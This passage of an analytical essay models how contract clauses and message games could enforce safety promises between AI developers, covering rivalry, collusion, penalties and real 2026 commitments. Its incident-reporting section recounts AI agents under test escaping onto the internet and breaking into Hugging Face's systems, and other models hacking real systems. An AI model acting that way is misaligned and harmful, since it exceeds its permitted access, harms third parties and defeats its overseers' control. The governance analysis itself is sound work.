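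Sealed statements also stop Lab B's denial from overriding Lab A's signal. Suppose 20% of promises fail by accident, for instance because key engineers leave, and Lab A's signal is wrong 5% of the time. If the signal indicates a breach, there is an 83% chance that one occurred. Lab A does best to report it, and Lab B does best to confess if it has broken its promise. The table compares the three forms of the clause using the revised figures.

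| Form of the clause | Guilty labs that falsely state "kept" | Guilty labs that pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, challenge, test | 21% | 2.5% |
| Accusation, test | No statement | 5% |
| Simultaneous statements, test | 0% | 0% |

All three versions work fairly well here, so the order of moves matters less than the theorems might suggest. The simultaneous version still has a practical advantage, because neither lab has to guess how often the other bluffs.

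### How people played it

Chen and colleagues tested a simultaneous-report mechanism in the laboratory. They report that it performed well in getting people to tell the truth, whether or not participants had complete information. It also led to efficient investment when the buyer and the seller both had to invest before trading. Truth-telling and efficiency were higher than under various other mechanisms from the literature.

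Participants were also willing to use the mechanism when they had a choice, whereas most pairs abandoned the one that Fehr and colleagues tested. The improved design seems to have made a considerable difference, which weakens the argument that people are not rational enough for message games.

The favourable theorem covers only small amounts of doubt, and a developer could easily see a competitor's safety work much less clearly than that. In the labs' version, a guilty Lab B loses 22 if it admits the breach and 25 if it lies and Lab A reports the breach. Lab B will therefore confess only if it thinks Lab A is at least 88% likely to report.

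A larger indemnity can partly make up for poor signals. With an indemnity of 500, the average cost is 5 for an honest lab and 50 for a guilty one. The drafters could then set the cash option at 40 and the payment for an admitted breach at 25. A lie would cost a guilty lab an average of 50 if Lab A reported it, so the guilty lab would confess if Lab A was more than 50% likely to report. Staff who work alongside Lab B's engineers might notice more than half of breaches, but a competitor that relies on published safety reports probably would not.

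Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, studies predictions that assume only that players are rational and share an initial belief in that rationality. He characterises which more specific predictions remain reliable when players have slight doubts about payoffs. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* still lists how to design simple, finite games for parties with incomplete information among the main unsolved problems.

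### When breaches become rare

The comparison of the three forms assumed that some breaches were accidental. If Lab B can prevent every breach, sealed statements lose their advantage. If Lab B always did the work, Lab A would be certain that the promise had been kept, so it would dismiss every alarm as an error and state "kept". Lab B could then skip the work safely. As with the three-stage clause, the labs end up in an equilibrium where Lab B breaks about 5% of its promises.

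Errors therefore have to be much rarer than breaches, which are themselves rare when the clause works. The same condition applies to the firm and the worker. If only one worker in 1,000 would accept the low wage, a signal with a 5% error rate would nearly always be wrong when it indicated such a worker, and the firm would ignore it.

Lab A's engineer could avoid this problem if their report did not affect what Lab A earned. In the mechanism of Kartik and colleagues, which relies on a slight preference for honesty, Lab B pays 15 if it admits a breach and a fine of 30 if the two statements differ. If the signal is wrong 5% of the time, Lab B would always do the work, because it would lose an average of 9.5 by doing the work and saying so, 16.5 by skipping it and admitting this, and 28.5 by skipping it and lying.

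The wording of the engineer's statement would matter, however, because an engineer who trusts the clause might honestly believe, even after an alarm, that Lab B did the work. The drafters should ask what the engineer saw, such as whether the agreed tests appeared in the shared records, rather than whether the engineer thinks Lab B kept its promise.

### Paying to find out

Lab A may also have to pay for a signal. In the equilibrium with a 5% breach rate, it gains nothing on average from acting on an alarm, so it would not pay anything for monitoring. Under the revised clause, a signal is worth 10 × (x − 0.05) to Lab A, where x is the share of promises Lab B breaks. If monitoring costs 1 per promise, Lab A will pay for it only if Lab B breaks at least 15% of its promises. With the original reward and fine of 30, the threshold would be 8.3%. The smaller reward and fine that protect an honest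 lab therefore also reduce Lab A's incentive to monitor.

*Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021) proves a more general limit. If learning the state costs too much, or the parties do not care about the state itself, every mechanism has an equilibrium in which nobody learns it, so no mechanism can reliably enforce a rule that depends on the state. However, the paper also shows that if one party cares about the state in a way that fits the rule closely enough, the designer can rely on that party's report and ignore the other's.

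While its model is in use, Lab B knows whether it did the work, and the indemnity costs it more after a breach. The drafters could therefore return to the standing indemnity and let Lab B pay 15 in cash instead of signing it. Lab B would still do the work, because doing it and signing costs 10 in total. Only a lab that had skipped the work would choose the cash, so the arbitrator could also tell from Lab B's choice whether it had done the work, and Lab A would not have to monitor or accuse anyone.

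## Checking whether a rival could exploit the clause

In the standard models, a buyer and a seller both gain from trading. Lab A and Lab B, however, compete for customers, so each may gain when the other loses money. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) cites Israel's 2020 auction of 5G spectrum as a case of bidders who wanted to raise each other's costs. The Cellcom group paid 30% more than a competitor for an inferior bundle, and its chief executive complained that the other bidders had chosen to hurt Cellcom even though it had chosen not to hurt them.

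Anger follows a provocation, but a competitor may want to harm a rival before anyone has wronged it. A clause that lets one developer impose costs on another gives the competitor a way to do so.

### What a rival's loss is worth

Suppose each lab maximises

own money − r × the other lab's money

The rivalry weight, r, is the value, in dollars, that a lab puts on each dollar its rival loses. If r is 0.1, a lab would pay up to $1 million to make its rival lose $10 million. According to Aradhye and colleagues, several auction models give bidders this kind of preference and predict that they will bid more aggressively.

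Suppose also that an open challenge costs Lab B 100, whether or not it is guilty, because customers delay signing contracts until the dispute is over. The rivalry weight, this delay cost and the clause's other figures are invented for illustration, and the calculations that follow do not come from a published model.

The value of r probably depends on the kind of loss. If customers switch from Lab B to Lab A during a dispute, Lab A gains directly. A fine doesn't send customers to Lab A, so it helps Lab A only by leaving Lab B with less to spend on its next model.

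*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) gives some early evidence on how customers move between developers. It uses daily usage data from January to April 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of competitors' models did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to expand the market instead of taking customers from others. Both findings suggest a fairly small r.

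However, Fradkin also found that popular apps used several developers' models at once, so their owners could probably switch quickly if one developer ran into trouble. The data exclude ChatGPT's own users, and the market has changed a lot since then. The drafters should therefore test the clause against a range of values.

### Two failures

Return to the original clause, with fines of 30 on both sides. Suppose first that Lab B broke its promise, stated "kept" and now faces a challenge. Signing the indemnity costs it 10 more on average than paying the cash, but turns Lab A's gain of 30 into a loss of 30. Lab B therefore signs if

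2 × r × fine > 10

With a fine of 30, this happens once r is above about 0.17. The delay cost makes no difference, because Lab B bears it whichever option it picks.

Now suppose Lab B kept its promise. If Lab A challenges anyway, Lab B signs the indemnity. Lab B loses the fine, an average of 2 under the indemnity and 100 from the delay, while Lab A loses its own fine. A false challenge therefore pays if

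r × (fine + 102) > fine

With a fine of 30, this happens once r is above about 0.23. Lab A would pay 30 to make Lab B lose 132. If Lab B expects a challenge, it will skip the safeguard work, because doing the work and being challenged would cost it 140, while skipping the work and admitting the breach would cost it 15.

In laboratory experiments, buyers feared false challenges even from sellers who had no competitive motive. A developer facing a competitor would have more reason to fear them.

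### Why one fine cannot prevent both

A larger fine makes a false challenge more expensive for Lab A, but it also lets a guilty Lab B do more damage by signing the indemnity.

| Rivalry weight | Smallest fine that deters false challenges | Largest fine at which a guilty Lab B pays the cash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11.3 | 50.0 |
| 0.15 | 18.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.20 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| 0.30 | 43.7 | 16.7 |

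The two limits on the fine, 102r / (1 − r) and 5 / r, are equal when the weight r is just under 0.20 and the fine is about 25. If r is any higher, no single fine can prevent both failures.

Even then, the clause can work in one case. Signing costs a guilty Lab B 18 more than it costs an innocent one, so a spiteful Lab A gains slightly more from challenging the guilty. With a fine of 47, Lab A would challenge only guilty labs if r lay between about 0.28 and 0.32, even though it would lose every challenge. The drafters are unlikely to know r that precisely.

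The drafters can do better by setting Lab A's reward and penalty separately. A guilty Lab B then signs if r × (reward + penalty) exceeds 10, and Lab A makes a false challenge if r × (Lab B's fine + 102) exceeds the penalty. The reward comes out of Lab B's fine, so the drafters should make both small. With a fine and reward of 1 and a penalty of 32, the clause prevents both failures as long as r is below 0.30. Shrinking the fine and reward further raises this limit only to about 0.31.

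Lab B would still admit a breach, since the delay alone would make lying much worse for it than paying 15. But a reward of 1 might not cover Lab A's legal fees, so Lab A might not challenge if it did not care about hurting its rival.

Other changes help more. In the version with an indemnity of 500, a cash option of 20 and a fine of 15 on Lab B, signing costs a guilty lab 30 more than paying. If the drafters raise Lab A's penalty to 53, that version prevents both failures as long as r is below about 0.44.

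The labs could also shorten the dispute. The arbitrator needs only a payment or a signature, so Lab B could answer a challenge within a day, before customers hear of it. With no delay cost and the original indemnity, a single fine of 9 would work until r reached about 0.55. Suspending Lab B's product launches while a challenge is open would increase the delay cost, even if it looked like a sensible safety measure.

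### What theory says about spiteful parties

No published work appears to apply message games to agreements between AI developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is close in subject. It models two governments that each decide whether to pause or advance an AI programme, but it relies on monitoring to catch a violation. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) is closer in method. In its protocol, AI agents put up collateral when they deliver work, and anyone can stake money on a claim that the work is wrong. Verifiers then check the work, and whoever was wrong loses their stake, but the labs' arbitrator can't make such a check.

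Theorists have studied spite more thoroughly in auctions. Aradhye and colleagues consider bidders who harm others only when it costs them nothing. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid, so a loser can raise its bid to just below the winner's and make the winner pay more.

Only threshold mechanisms can sell one item in a way that rules this out while still giving bidders a reason to be truthful and no reason to regret taking part. The seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order and offers each the item at a price set in advance, so no bidder can affect what another pays. But such a mechanism cannot treat all bidders alike, or guarantee that the item goes to whoever values it most, unless it never sells the item at all.

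A lab with only this mild kind of spite would not pay 30 to make a false challenge, so the original clause is safe from it, but a clause that lets Lab A accuse its rival for free is not. In computer science, *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) studies protocols for exchanging items or signing contracts between similar parties, who will wrong each other if they can do so without being wronged themselves.

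A contract leaves no opening for revenge or rivalry if neither party's choices affect the other's payoff. *Mechanism design and intentions* (Bierbrauer and Netzer, 2016) shows that a rule with this property can work even if the designer knows nothing about how the parties respond to kindness or unkindness. *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences* (Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea with buyers and sellers in the laboratory. Under a conventional mechanism, buyers who valued the good highly could reduce the seller's earnings by understating its value, at almost no cost to themselves, and a noticeable share did. These lies disappeared when neither party's report could affect the payoff of an honest counterpart.

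The safer mechanism earned the seller less on average, because there were too few spiteful buyers to justify the profit it gave up. Bierbrauer and colleagues then removed each side's influence over the other's payoff only at the points where they had seen people lie. This version earned more than the conventional mechanism.

The clause with challenges cannot have this property in the test, where it matters most. Lab A has a financial reason to distinguish a guilty Lab B from an innocent one only because Lab A's payoff depends on what Lab B chooses in the test, which also means that Lab B can hurt Lab A through that choice.

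The standing indemnity with a cash option does have the property, as long as the cash goes to an outsider. Lab A has no move and no money at stake, so r has no effect on Lab B's choice. Fehr and colleagues note that contracts of this kind can still reward an investment that benefits the investor. Safeguard work is such an investment under the indemnity, because it reduces what Lab B expects to pay.

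### Challenges that extract secrets

A competitor might also make a challenge to learn about the other lab. The original clause reveals little, because Lab B's choice shows only whether it expects the indemnity to cost more or less than 10. The number-based contract for unforeseen breaches reveals more, because Lab A chooses the options it offers Lab B. Each challenge therefore shows whether Lab B values an action above or below a figure that Lab A picked. A few failed challenges could give Lab A a good estimate of Lab B's expected profits.

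A bigger risk is that Lab A could profit from seeing Lab B's evidence. In one version of the test, an honest Lab B proves itself by handing over its working record. If Lab A could read the record and learned something worth 40, a false challenge would earn it 10 after a fine of 30, even if it had no wish to hurt Lab B. An independent evaluator should therefore receive the record and report only whether it is genuine. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses verifiable confidential computing, which aims to let outsiders check claims about a computation without seeing the sensitive data.

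Antitrust law gives the labs another reason to limit what they disclose. Lawfare notes that safety collaboration may face greater antitrust uncertainty if it requires access to unreleased models and proprietary safety research. Lab A may need such access to notice a breach. A challenge procedure that passed commercial information between competitors would increase the risk that a court refuses to enforce the agreement.

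### When silence suits both labs

So far, Lab A has been too eager to challenge. The opposite danger, too few challenges, arises if both labs have made the same promise and both would like to break it. Each skips the work, states "kept" and doesn't challenge the other, which saves each lab 8 per model.

Either lab could break this understanding by challenging the other just before the deadline. If r is zero, the challenger would gain 30 once, but both labs would then have to do the work on every later model. Silence therefore lasts only if the labs expect to keep dealing with each other. The table shows the minimum chance of continuing from one model to the next needed to make silence worthwhile.

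| | Reward for a valid challenge is 30 | Reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No rivalry | 79% | 11% |
| Rivalry weight of 0.1 | 86% | 63% |

Rivalry between the labs helps the public, because a lab that likes to see its competitor lose money is more tempted to report a breach. But the small reward that protects the clause from spiteful use also makes it much easier for both labs to stay silent. The drafters have to decide whether they are more worried about hostility or collusion between the labs.

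Outsiders would bear the harm. Suppose a serious incident would cost the public 1,000. Raising its probability from 1% to 10% to save a lab 8 would then cost the public an average of 90 per model. If the labs stay silent, the indemnity pays nothing, because Lab B signs it only after a challenge. Giving other developers the right to challenge would make it harder for the labs to agree to stay silent, provided those developers could see the breach and were not part of the agreement. Under the standing indemnity, the labs gain nothing by staying silent, because Lab B owes compensation whether or not anyone accuses it.

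### Selling the threat of a challenge

Lab A may profit more from threatening a false challenge than from making one. Suppose r is 0.3, the fine is 30, and an honest Lab B has already stated "kept". A false challenge would give Lab A a net benefit of 9.6, so Lab B has reason to believe the threat. Taking rivalry into account, both labs would be better off with any payment from Lab B to Lab A between about 7 and 95 than with the challenge. Lab A could also ask for something other than money, such as a licence or a delayed launch, which would be harder for an arbitrator to notice.

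Lab A could also sell its silence about a real breach. With no rivalry, a valid challenge would cost Lab B 140 and bring Lab A 30, so the labs could settle for any amount between 30 and 140. This would still punish Lab B, since even the lowest payment is twice what it would pay for admitting the breach. But nobody outside the two companies would learn that the model lacked its safeguards. The contract could require the labs to file every settlement with the arbitrator, although they could evade that requirement as easily as the bans on side deals.

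Repeated dealings discourage false challenges. If both labs have made promises, Lab B can answer a false challenge from Lab A with one of its own. Suppose r is 0.3 and one false challenge would lead the labs to challenge each other over every later model. Each would then lose 162 per model. Lab A would give up the immediate benefit of 9.6 from a false challenge if, after each model, there were at least an 8% chance of continuing to the next.

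This restraint disappears if a lab expects to leave the industry or to gain a lead that nobody can challenge. *Agreements Have a Clock* models an extreme case in which a government breaks out too late for its rival to respond, so it faces no later punishment. A long relationship also makes it easier for labs to stay silent about shared breaches, but only if they are far more confident that it will last.

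### Repeat offenders and a third developer

The drafters could raise the penalty for a challenger who keeps losing. If Lab A's penalty doubled to 60 after one failed challenge, a second false challenge would leave it about 20 worse off when r is 0.3. But the higher penalty would also encourage a guilty Lab B to sign, which it would now do once r exceeded 0.11. Lab B could also sign after a valid first challenge so that Lab A would face the higher penalty in its next challenge.

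*The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that larger fines deter cheating but may also discourage companies from joining, whereas fewer false sanctions help deter cheating and encourage companies to join. Instead of raising fines, the drafters could require a named engineer to sign Lab A's next accusation after a failed challenge.

Sending the fines to a third developer, Lab C, has a surprisingly strong effect if Lab C competes with both labs. Suppose each lab dislikes Lab C's gains as much as it dislikes the other's. When a guilty Lab B signs, it makes Lab A 60 worse off and Lab C 60 better off. These effects cancel out for Lab B, so it pays the cash to save itself 10, whatever r is. Lab A also becomes less willing to make a false challenge, because doing so would give money to a competitor. With fines of 30, Lab A would make a false challenge only if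 r exceeded about 0.42. The drafters could now also raise the fines without spoiling the test.

Daske and March (2024), in *Efficient incentives with social preferences*, find that a third party helps in a similar way. They study groups whose members may be selfish, altruistic or spiteful and keep these feelings private. The members of any group of three or more can use payments among themselves to reach an efficient decision on terms every member will accept. The method adds payments that depend on how much each member says it cares about the others, and Daske and March prove that such payments cannot work for a group of two. The result assumes that members can make payments of any size and that their private information is independent, so it does not directly cover the labs.

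Lab C would also have a motive to interfere. It receives 60 whenever a challenge fails, so it could pay Lab A to make a false one. Lab C could refund the 30 that Lab A would lose and keep the other 30, which came from Lab B. To prevent this, the arbitrator could again draw the recipient by lot after Lab B has chosen, this time from five competing developers. A single accomplice would then expect to receive only 12, too little to cover Lab A's loss.

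## Applying the checks to promises AI developers have made

The invented clause depends on Lab A's staff working closely enough with Lab B's to know whether Lab B did the safeguard work. Real AI developers see much less of each other. In 2026, some of them promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, held back training or a release until they had better safeguards, or told others about serious incidents. A message game could enforce promises to do these things only if a competitor would notice a breach and the breach would still affect the offender's choices when the game began.

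### What developers can see of each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI's account of the tests covers jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), hallucination and scheming, among other things. According to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models, but it was concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

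Tests of a finished model show how it behaves, but not what its developer did before releasing it. A model that behaves well may have had months of safeguard work or very little. If it behaves badly, anyone with access can record its answers and show them to a court. Testing Lab B's model would therefore give Lab A either something it could already prove in court or only a hint about Lab B's safeguard work.

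A developer can also withdraw the access. Mezha reports that Anthropic blocked OpenAI from its tools earlier in the month in which the two companies published their results, because OpenAI might have broken the terms of use while training its GPT models. Anthropic could act on its suspicion by cutting off a customer, without a court or a message game.

The closest real example of such a contract is an agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in September 2026. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes it as legally binding. Each company would test the other's commercial models, which paying customers can already use, and promise not to keep the data. But neither company could easily tell whether the other had kept its data, and a message game cannot reveal a breach that only the offender knows about.

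Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), names six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement on sharing information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides into three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
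- threats, meaning attempts to steal or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says members have shared information of all these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. A member would not normally learn from any of it that another had skipped a safety test. The sharing is also voluntary, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how anyone would enforce it.

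### Letting evaluators work inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. As a first step, he proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in the words of The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

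On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the limits on contact with staff.

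| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack; OpenAI must hear of it before any substantive talk with staff it has not approved |
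| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material; Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff say |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI's programme was very narrow in scope. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge. In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was not giving full employee-like access either, partly because both companies have intellectual property to protect.

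This dispute is mostly about what "employee-like" means. Anthropic and a judge can both read the terms that OpenAI and its assessors have published. If the two companies wanted to bind each other, they could define the access they meant, for example as access to internal messages and private interviews with any employee. An ordinary contract clause could then penalise a company that refused to give it.

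A message game might help with a less visible breach, but the simplest contract would let the evaluators decide whether the breach had occurred. Suppose Lab B grants all the promised access but tells its engineers to discuss awkward results only in person. Lab A would be unlikely to find out, because its staff do not work at Lab B, but the evaluators might. If the contract made their signed finding conclusive, much as a building contract can let an architect certify the work, the breach would be verifiable and the labs would not need a message game.

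That solution relies on the evaluators being honest and independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. A reward for proving a breach would also give them a stake in the result, so their pay should not depend on what they report. Other business with the developer could also affect their independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

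If the labs still wanted a test choice, they could ask Lab B, once challenged, either to pay 5 in cash or to give a different evaluator a month of unrestricted access. (The figures in this section, like those for the invented clause, are illustrative and in millions of dollars.) If that month would cost an open lab 1 in staff time and a lab with something to hide 12, only the lab with something to hide would pay the 5. But the choice shows only whether Lab B still has something to hide, so a lab that withheld records last year and no longer minds who sees them would also choose the month of access and pass.

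As with Lab B's working record, the evaluator should report only its conclusions to Lab A, and a randomly chosen outsider should collect any fine.

### Holding back training or release

In August and September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back some of its work until it had better safeguards. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also paused work on its next model, Astra.

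A promise to hold back a release is fairly easy to monitor, because everyone, including the court, can see when a model goes on sale. But the court cannot see whether the safeguards were ready by then, so this is the part of the promise that the original clause covers. Lab A must know about the safeguard work, however, and the tests that developers have run on each other's models would give it only a noisy signal.

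A pause in training is much harder to see. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned the nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance and left out underground tests.

Even the company that pauses may not know whether it has fully stopped. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says staff had reported that all work with one family of internal models was shut down by July 23. It later found another saved version of a model from the same family, which it shut down on July 29. A developer could therefore say "kept" in good faith and be wrong. Whether the promise was kept would then not be common knowledge, so the standard argument would not apply.

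A breach would at least still affect Lab B's payoffs, because Lab B would own a better-trained model. This suggests a test that needs no accuser. On the first day of a pause, Lab B deposits a copy of its model. When the pause ends, it must either continue from that copy and discard everything it has trained since, or pay a fixed sum.

Suppose secret training during the pause is worth 40 to Lab B and the fixed sum is 50. If Lab B really paused, it continues from the deposited copy and loses nothing. If it cheated, it does better by discarding the extra training than by paying 50 to keep it, so it gains nothing from cheating. If the sum were 10, a cheating Lab B would pay, keep the training and come out 30 ahead.

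The arbitrator would not learn from this which labs had cheated, but cheating would no longer be worthwhile. Someone does have to confirm that Lab B's next model started from the deposited copy. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes allow METR to sample saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An evaluator with similar access to every large run could perhaps do the check. Lab B's engineers would still remember what they had learned from the secret training, so the lab would keep some benefit from breaking its promise.

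Any payment should go to an outsider rather than a competitor. A competitor already benefits when Lab B holds back a product, and receiving the payment would give it another reason to want the pause to go badly.

### Telling others about serious incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The dates show who could have enforced a promise to report the incident. They come from OpenAI's technical report, Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

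| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| By May 26 | Models under test reached the open internet | A team at OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody yet connected the attack with OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack, which it had reported to law enforcement | The public knew of the attack but not who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Still nobody knew the source |
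| July 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about its own systems | OpenAI saw no link with Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among files its agents had stored, and called the company | Both companies suspected the link |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Everyone |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence, which was more than a week after the attack began (ten days, according to Tom's Hardware). OpenAI would have kept a promise to report an incident within three days of discovering it if the three days were counted from July 20, but would have broken it by weeks if they were counted from when a team saw models escaping onto the internet in May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June also had not stopped the test. The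 drafters would have to decide whether an escape that has not yet harmed anyone counts as an incident.

On these dates, no competing developer knew of a breach that it could not prove. OpenAI itself had not made the connection until July 20. Once it had, a court could examine the evidence, which included matching credentials and a server name that had turned up in both companies' investigations. The obstacle was detection, which a message game does not help with.

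Victims are not reliable witnesses either. Hugging Face noticed its intruder but could not identify it. Some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into that summer never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

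A contract could instead require Lab B to list its serious incidents every six months, and then either pay 15 in cash or promise to pay 100 if an incident missing from the list came to light within two years. Suppose a lab that has searched its records and found nothing expects a 5% chance of having to pay the 100, and a lab hiding an incident expects a 40% chance. The promise would cost the first lab 5 on average and the second lab 40, so the first would make the promise and the second would pay the 15. The promise should also cover incidents that Lab B did not know about, so that Lab B has a reason to look for them.

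By paying the cash, Lab B would in effect announce that it had something to hide. Suppose exposure would cost it 60 in lost customers and lawsuits. Paying the cash then costs 75 in total. Signing costs 64 on average, 40 for the promise plus a 40% chance of losing the 60 anyway, so Lab B signs and the test fails. Doubling the promised payment to 200 raises Lab B's cost of signing to 104 and restores the test, while signing still costs the innocent lab only 10.

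The 60 may be far too low for a large incident. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a company that expects such a suit would pay a great deal to keep an incident quiet. A state that sues can also demand internal documents, while a competitor using a message game can't.

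The victim of an incident is a natural recipient of the payment, because it bears the loss and the prospect of money would encourage it to investigate. But the victim might accept a private settlement and say nothing. Potential victims and AI developers often do business together. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face before the attack, and Anthropic has since been discussing an evaluator's role with Hugging Face. The contract should therefore make Lab B report private settlements with victims too.

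Developers don't usually send these reports to competitors. Material from the Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as one-way, typically from industry to an authority. The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the July attack. A contract could close that gap by covering every model a developer runs, released or not.

### Whether any of these promises is a contract

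A court cannot enforce a message game that nobody has signed. With some exceptions, American and English courts enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return. Anthropic and OpenAI made their September pledges to the public, and neither gave the other anything in return. In his reply to Amodei, Altman seems to agree with an idea rather than accept an offer.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, 2026, is no stronger. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They made voluntary commitments to safety practices, including outside audits. PYMNTS reports that the accord carries no penalties and does not oblige the companies to publish their audit results. OpenAI has presented its four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord, but Mowshowitz points out that it did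 not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. A company can change which promise it is keeping when no contract fixes the wording.

The agreements with evaluators are probably contracts, but each binds a developer only to its evaluator, so a competitor such as OpenAI could not sue Anthropic for narrowing METR's access.

A more formal arrangement may follow. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working on safety with both competitors. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Such a body could define terms like "employee-like access" and keep a list of arbitrators. It should not collect the fines, because its founders would then be paying the money to their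 own organization.

### The rule against penalties

If two labs signed the original clause, a court might refuse to enforce the fines. Under section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, parties may fix damages in advance only at an amount that is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and how hard the loss is to prove. An unreasonably large amount is a penalty, which a court will not enforce.

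English law has been more generous since *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015). The founder of an advertising business sold shares that gave the buyer control, then broke a promise not to compete. Under the contract, he lost the remaining instalments of the price, worth tens of millions of dollars. The UK Supreme Court upheld this. It asked whether the consequence was "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the buyer in having the promise kept, and found that the buyer had a strong interest in protecting what it had bought.

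The payment of 15 for an admitted breach has a good chance of being enforced under either test. Lab A would find it very hard to prove its losses from a competitor's missing safeguards, which favours a fixed sum. The fine of 30 is more doubtful because it is meant to deter lying and comes on top of a payment that already covers the breach. In England, the rule against penalties applies only to sums that fall due because of a breach. Lab B owes the fine as soon as Lab A challenges it, guilty or not, so Lab A could argue that the rule does not apply. But courts in both countries look at what a term does, not just what the parties call it.

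Without the fine, the original clause would not work. A guilty lab would lose 10 by lying and 15 by admitting the breach, so it would lie. Lab A would have no reward for challenging, since its reward came out of the fine.

The drafters can avoid the problem by not fining Lab B. They can keep the earlier version's indemnity of 500 and cash option of 20, but have the cash go to Lab A. If Lab B signs the indemnity, Lab A's challenge has failed, and Lab A pays an outsider 25.

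| How the game ends | Lab B, if it kept the promise | Lab B, if it broke the promise | Lab A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B states "broken" | −15 | −15 | +15 |
| Lab B states "kept", no challenge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenge, Lab B pays cash | −20 | −20 | +20 |
| Challenge, Lab B signs the indemnity | −5 | −50 | −25 |

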